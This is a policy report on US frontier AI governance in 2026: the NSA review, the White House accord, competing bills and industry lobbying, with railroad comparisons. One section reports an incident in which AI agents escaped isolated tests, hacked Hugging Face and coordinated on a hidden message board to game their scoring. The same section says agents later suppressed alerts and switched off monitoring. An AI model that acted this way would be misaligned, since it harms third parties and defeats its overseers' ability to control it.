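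The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the review. National security agencies build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If so, and the developer is taking part, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The federation objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It wants independent, government-funded research centres to assess the tests, and published criteria for choosing the partners.

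The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A company that released a model on the tenth day of a review would have broken no existing law, just as the railroad broke none at Revere in 1871.

Some observers nevertheless treat the review as a form of approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in the newsletter Transformer that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Hashim had argued in October that a draft bill from Anthropic could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). That argument assumes that officials already have some legal means of stopping such a release.

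The evidence that the government can pressure AI companies is stronger than the evidence that it has legal power over them. Before the June order, people at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". A company that refused a review would be refusing the national security agencies while the White House was still deciding how much to regulate. Massachusetts's railroad commission relied on similar pressure from 1869, because companies knew the legislature could pass something harsher. But that commission published its opinions, whereas the AI tests are classified, so voters cannot tell whether a company ignored a warning.

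A developer probably cannot easily refuse the review while this administration wants it. But a later president could end it in a day, as Trump ended Biden's reporting rule, so the review does not meet the definition of a binding rule.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with the Trump administration. It committed them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 promises, did not sign the accord. It is voluntary and set no dates, though the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

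A meeting on 3 December between the six companies and a White House task force produced the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The controls should keep models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January to review compliance.

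The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. In 1907, by contrast, the ICC told every railroad how to keep its books and could send its own examiners to read them. The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company that has not will not be fined.

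### Who should make the rules, Congress or the states?

Congress spent much of 2026 debating whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier developers and, for three years, blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identified three state laws on frontier developers that the draft could have displaced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

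In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Biden's order and SB 53 had already used that threshold. The bill's preemption was narrower, overriding new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but it would have left states mostly free to regulate how people use AI, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

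Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate draft bill. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, overridden state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord.

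The case for federal preemption of state AI rules is that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a single federal statute to replace it. The state coupler laws of the 1880s did cause railroads this kind of problem.

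That argument is strongest when state rules conflict. So far, California and New York require largely the same documents, though with different deadlines and regulators, and a developer can publish one safety framework for both. Compliance costs would rise if several states began to license models, or if one state required a test that another banned.

Opponents worry mainly about what Congress would give the public in exchange for preempting state laws. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for binding federal standards that states could exceed. They warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted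 state laws.

In 1897, Justice Brewer found that the federal railroad act lacked the clear rate-setting language that eleven states already had in their laws. If Congress stops states from writing AI rules, it also stops them from testing wording that Congress might later need.

### The three bills on the table in December

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each of these three main bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table follows their comparison.

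| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| License needed before release | No | No, but models must meet federal standards | Yes |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Government can block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

A license requirement and a power to block can lead to the same decision, but regulatory delay holds up a release only when a license is required. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until an official approves it, so a slow regulator costs the company money. If the government can only block releases, the company can release a model unless an official acts in time. Congress faced the same choice with freight rates, and until 1910 it did not let the ICC suspend an increase before it took effect.

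The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which may make its blocking power hard to use. Without a written standard, an official who blocks a model has to justify each decision from scratch, and the ICC's early years showed how long companies can argue about a word like "reasonable".

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three on substance. It would require models to be tested before internal use as well as before release, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors also promise civil penalties in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy,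 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

It is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican from Utah. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The bill may have lost its leading Republican because it dropped preemption.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those provisions would start in September 2028, three years after the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported. That delay is much shorter than the seven years railroads eventually got to fit couplers, but the couplers on the market changed little in those years, whereas developers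 now release several generations of models in 18 months.

None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed lapse then, so the sponsors will need to introduce all three in the next Congress.

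## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and who has answered for it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, on computers it had meant to isolate from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents, each a copy of a model working on a task independently, got out and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI told them to. They were trying to cheat on the test. In their recorded reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

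Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, so American officials had to use laws written mostly for other purposes. California's attorney general went to court within four months.

### How big was it?

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work there. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of it, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

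The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In an earlier post, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. From 13 to 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's own research computers and gained administrator access to a group of them.

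The count of agents is better supported than the account of the damage. METR took no payment, and its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and reasoned. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not how well the safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. On those questions the public has mainly OpenAI's own account, which the company says it checked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

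### From break-in to lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | Days from OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | about 56 before | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 11 July | 10 before | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | 5 before | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
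| 18 August | 28 after | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | 36 after | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| Early September | about 45 after | News of California's investigation |
| 20 September | 61 after | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models until 1 October |
| Mid-October | about 85 after | By now the European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
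| 12 November | 114 after | Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies |
| 16 November | 118 after | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | 136 after | Bloomberg reports that the EU plans formal investigations |

This is fast by railroad standards, mostly because the facts came out early. The Crédit Mobilier contracts of 1867 stayed out of the newspapers for five years, but the government sued within about a year once they were public.

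OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself within days. By 24 July other AI executives were asking for details, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information.

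OpenAI decided on both pauses itself. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the first covered some reinforcement learning (training by reward). The second followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI lost research time, so the pauses were a consequence of a kind, but it also chose how long they lasted.

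### What the public knows only from OpenAI

Hugging Face found the break-in on its own and announced it before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Without OpenAI's disclosure, though, the public might not have learned whose agents they were. OpenAI also reported what had gone wrong before the break-in. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed.

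Accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI found out. According to its own August account, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which staff connected to Hugging Face the next day. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In both versions, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

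California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sent subpoenas. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. The complaint describes the rest of OpenAI's answer as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If a company resists a subpoena, the state needs a judge to enforce it, as the ICC did when a railroad ignored an order. A lawsuit gives the state another way to demand documents.

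Bonta had an unusual source of leverage over OpenAI. He cleared the company's 2025 restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Other frontier developers may have made no such agreement with the state.

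METR wants outside investigators to be able to do more than a company's invitation allows. It proposes that independent researchers investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents, including whether particular training caused it and whether the company's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI took five weeks to finish its report, which covered questions that METR's investigators had no permission to examine.

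The lawsuit could also make companies less willing to publish. Much of the evidence that OpenAI missed warnings is in its own August report, and a company that had published less would have been harder to sue. But silence is also risky, because Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion, and a company caught hiding its part would face a much stronger claim of deception.

### What California claims

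Bonta filed the 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI and the foundation that shares its name. One of the two old ideas it relies on is public nuisance, a condition that endangers or unreasonably disturbs a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Public officials can ask a court to end a public nuisance. The alleged nuisance here is the way OpenAI tests its models. The state argues that the tests endanger anything connected to the internet, including power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

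The other is deception. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges under this law that OpenAI falsely told the public it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

The known damage was modest, which makes the nuisance claim harder to win. The state's case depends largely on what agents might do next time, and OpenAI can answer that it has since isolated its tests better and begun to monitor them. But the state has some evidence that the danger continued. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

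The deception claim looks easier to prove because it depends on what OpenAI said and what it was doing at the time. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it admits the software was not running on the tests that led to the break-in. It also says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A court would still have to decide whether the company's earlier statements promised monitoring of that kind of test.

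Bonta is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change its practices, along with civil penalties and the profits the company made from the conduct. These remedies are meant to protect the public and would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). His point about the other labs is fair. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that developers were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control.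 Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which press coverage attributed to an Anthropic model, and access to an Australian government health database.

The reply can hurt OpenAI's defence. The state's case rests on the attack having been foreseeable, and if every developer knew that agents escape from tests, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. The reply helps OpenAI more if it means that nobody yet knows how to prevent these escapes, so that even a careful company would have failed. OpenAI's own report makes that hard to argue. After the break-in, the company measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls it has in ChatGPT. OpenAI had left those protections off to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

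### Why SB 53 is not on the cover

The complaint's first page lists two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance section of the Civil Code. It does not list SB 53, and the reports by Boone and Lecher do not explain why.

Two reasons seem likely. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, and nobody has alleged that the break-in caused harm on the scale the law defines. The state also enforces SB 53 with fines, while the older laws let it ask for changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which is what Bonta mostly wants.

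Even so, the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That is close to a breach of SB 53, which forbids developers from violating the safety frameworks they publish. The state might still try to use a breach of SB 53 to prove its case under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices. For now, the first large state lawsuit over an AI agent's cyberattack relies mainly on laws that are not specific to AI.

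### Can a company be liable for a hack that nobody ordered?

No court has decided whether a developer is legally responsible when its software breaks into another company without anyone intending it. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law depends on whether someone acted knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. California's claims avoid that problem. The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack if it can persuade a judge that running dangerous models without proper safeguards was itself unlawful.

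OpenAI's strongest defense is that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The state's strongest reply is that a team had seen forbidden internet access in May. If the judge accepts the state's theory, developers would owe the public a general duty of care in testing without any new statute. But the case could take years, and a settlement would leave the question open. For interstate railroads, it took a federal statute in 1908 to settle the similar question of whether a company had to pay a worker hurt by a fellow employee's mistake.

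### The European inquiries

The European Commission has firmer powers on paper, but it could enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), relaying Bloomberg's report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

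Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. Their argument is strongest for the experimental model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to put it on the market. American rules have a similar gap, because the federal review of new models takes place shortly before release and so doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. The coalition of attorneys general said OpenAI had "released" the model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but OpenAI says it was only ever a research prototype.

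## How AI companies influence the rules written for them

While California and the European Commission were questioning OpenAI about the break-in, AI companies were spending record sums to influence American lawmakers. Railroads had done the same with free passes and unexplained vouchers. The AI money is easier to trace, because companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying and super PACs must name their donors.

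### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The two AI developers account for much of the growth, though they started from a low base. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives these figures:

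| Company | Lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

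These totals don't show what the companies asked for or whether they got it. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, by a count that POGO cites, and about half aim to reduce harms. Some of the extra lobbying is probably a reaction to those bills.

### Election money in 2026

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, started some months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed's pages *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which are part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

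| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic and its staff |
| Election spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

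Both networks also include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. White's tracker shows only $80.8 million in the network's super PACs. The other $59 million or more may be pledges or money in the nonprofit. Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the opposing network, claimed in June to have raised over $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

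Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). It barred the use of its money for elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition may matter less than it seems, because money for a group's other work frees its remaining donations for campaigns. Anthropic employees also gave $3.15 million directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

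Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on this one. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it opposed, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks then became cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign finance observers attributed to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public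 First spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman who lost his seat, and $960,000 to get an Alabama Republican through a primary, but the Alabama candidate lost in November (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

An overall win rate is a poor guide to what this money achieved. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but that included wins in all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI networks' losses are also weak evidence that political spending doesn't work, since Democrats won control of Congress and many Republicans would have lost anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

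Election money can also influence legislators who keep their seats. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that the last prominent sponsor faced $8 million in opposition spending. Money can reward sponsors too. Public First spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act draft. She may have attracted the money because she already favoured regulation, and the spending records don't show whether her support or the money came first.

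### What experts described in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies were influencing American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any of these election groups existed. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank staff, a few of them European. None worked at a company that developed general-purpose models. The researchers gave them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

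| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by framing regulation as losing a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or supplying academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

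Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important at the time, though another expected them to become so. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, so the counts indicate which concerns were most common among these experts but do not measure companies' influence.

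The study's evidence on staff movement is anecdotal. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Technology companies also helped pay for staff inside government. Some interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem. Others expected it to grow once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

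People also move from industry into government. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future. That doesn't show that he favours the firm, but it means the companies negotiated with someone who knew their business as an investor.

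Officials' need for expertise may be harder to deal with than lobbying because it persists even if nobody behaves badly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn to dominant technology companies that have a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly notes that capture can happen without corruption. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which both knows and produces the statistics.

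Companies' control over access to their models makes this dependence worse. An official who doubts a company's account of its model needs to test the model, and American law gives no federal official a general right to do so. METR's investigators saw OpenAI's records in August because OpenAI invited them, on terms that excluded the safeguards from review. Railroads had similar control over their records until 1906, when the ICC gained the right to inspect their books.

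### The RAISE Act between passage and signature

The maximum fine under New York's RAISE Act fell from $30 million in the bill the legislature passed to $3 million in the amended law. Technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul to scale the bill back before she signed it, and the super PAC Leading the Future launched with about $100 million between the bill's passage and signing.

Apart from any lobbying, Hochul also wanted to match California's SB 53 more closely. Any influence companies had on that law therefore carried over to New York without a second round of lobbying. But New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting most safety incidents and created an office to oversee developers, so the companies did not get everything. Showing that lobbying caused the cut in fines would require the companies' requests and the governor's drafts, in chronological order.

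### Companies that hire their own auditors

The White House accord is a clearer case of companies shaping their own rules, because they negotiated and signed it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a continuation of self-regulation. President Trump said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A voluntary accord does not require the steps that a federal agency must normally take when it writes a regulation, which are to publish a proposal and consider public comments.

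The accord names no auditors, so each company will hire its own. Suppose a company pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor finds that monitoring software was switched off during a dangerous test, as OpenAI's was before the break-in. If the auditor reports this plainly, it may lose next year's contract to a more lenient rival. Every auditor can see this incentive without the company threatening anyone.

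People in the audit business have made this criticism too. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord's terms on independent assessment (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that rules are needed so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out, but their account of the incentive is sound.

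The AI companies will write the standards for their audits as well as choose the auditor. American public companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to common accounting standards, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect them.

One remedy is for government to assign the evaluators. An official or a lottery would match an approved evaluator to each company, and a common fund would pay a fixed fee, so an evaluator could not lose business by reporting bad news.

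There is good evidence for this idea from another field. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three fellow economists studied several hundred industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not explain the result. Pollution from a chimney is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

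If evaluators are assigned to AI developers, whoever assigns them also needs to be independent. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is meant to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If that office wanted good relations with a developer, it could influence which evaluator the developer got.

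Hadfield and Clark propose that companies instead buy regulation from private regulators that the government oversees. A government might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulators trying to sell their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat on the government's goals, and that overseeing the regulators would take robust public funding.

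### Later attempts to measure influence

Two newer studies try to count the kinds of influence described in the 2024 interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases. The most common patterns were casting regulation as a threat to innovation, and avoiding existing law or interpreting it contentiously. The counts show which tactics journalists reported, but not how often those tactics changed a rule. Breaking copyright law is also not in itself regulatory capture.

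*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. After adjusting for comment length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were swamping officials with technical material.

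The result counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with information in public comments. It doesn't cover private meetings and dinners, which several of the experts in 2024 gave as examples of advocacy, and a company with good access to officials may not need to submit a long comment.

### Do the companies cancel each other out?

The main reply to these worries is that the companies want different things. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions on opposite sides of the Bores race, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive were among the donors. The railroads were divided too, but they did not fund rival campaigns for and against regulation on this scale.

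This rivalry protects the public only where the companies disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how strict the law should be, but both signed an accord that lets them choose their own auditors. No rich company has an obvious reason to campaign to give up that choice.

Some companies also ask for regulation, which critics consider self-serving. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, says that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". George Stigler took this view of regulation in general. That view fits rules that small companies cannot afford to follow, but the main duties in SB 53 apply only to the largest developers. One of Wei's interviewees thought the argument about keeping out competitors made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. *Reverse regulatory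 capture* is named for the tactic of crying "capture" to defeat regulation, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such complaints, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

Officials who refused to hear from companies would write worse rules because they would lack the companies' expertise. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. They define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so persuading officials to adopt a good rule is not capture, and neither is lobbying that fails.

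It is difficult to agree on what the public interest is. Interviewees gave 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve. It is easier to look at how officials behave when they have a choice. The best evidence about the ICC came from this approach, which showed that the commission demanded proof from truckers that it did not demand from railroads. For AI, comparable evidence would be an agency overruling its own technical staff after a private meeting, or enforcing a rule against a small developer but excusing a large one for the same breach.

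By that standard, the RAISE Act looks like ordinary bargaining, in which companies probably won lower fines but still faced a binding law. The accord is harder to classify because it replaced no existing rule. It would come close to capture if officials accepted the hired auditors' approval as a reason to block a stricter law, because the companies would then control the evidence the government used to decide whether to regulate them.

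## Which features of the railroads carry over to frontier AI developers

Writers who compare AI developers with railroads draw different lessons. Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, interviewed the historian Richard White and stressed how one industry can dominate an economy and its politics. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, looked to steamboats, food and early motor vehicles for advice on writing AI law. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want to revive for AI some of the rules American law once applied to railroads and utilities. Wilson, speaking about Big Tech in 2019, warned against reviving such rules.

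These arguments rest on different features of the railroads, and AI developers do not share all of them.

### Few companies, enormous fixed costs

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. As with railroad track, most of the expense comes before the first customer pays, and once the chips are running, almost any paying work is worth taking.

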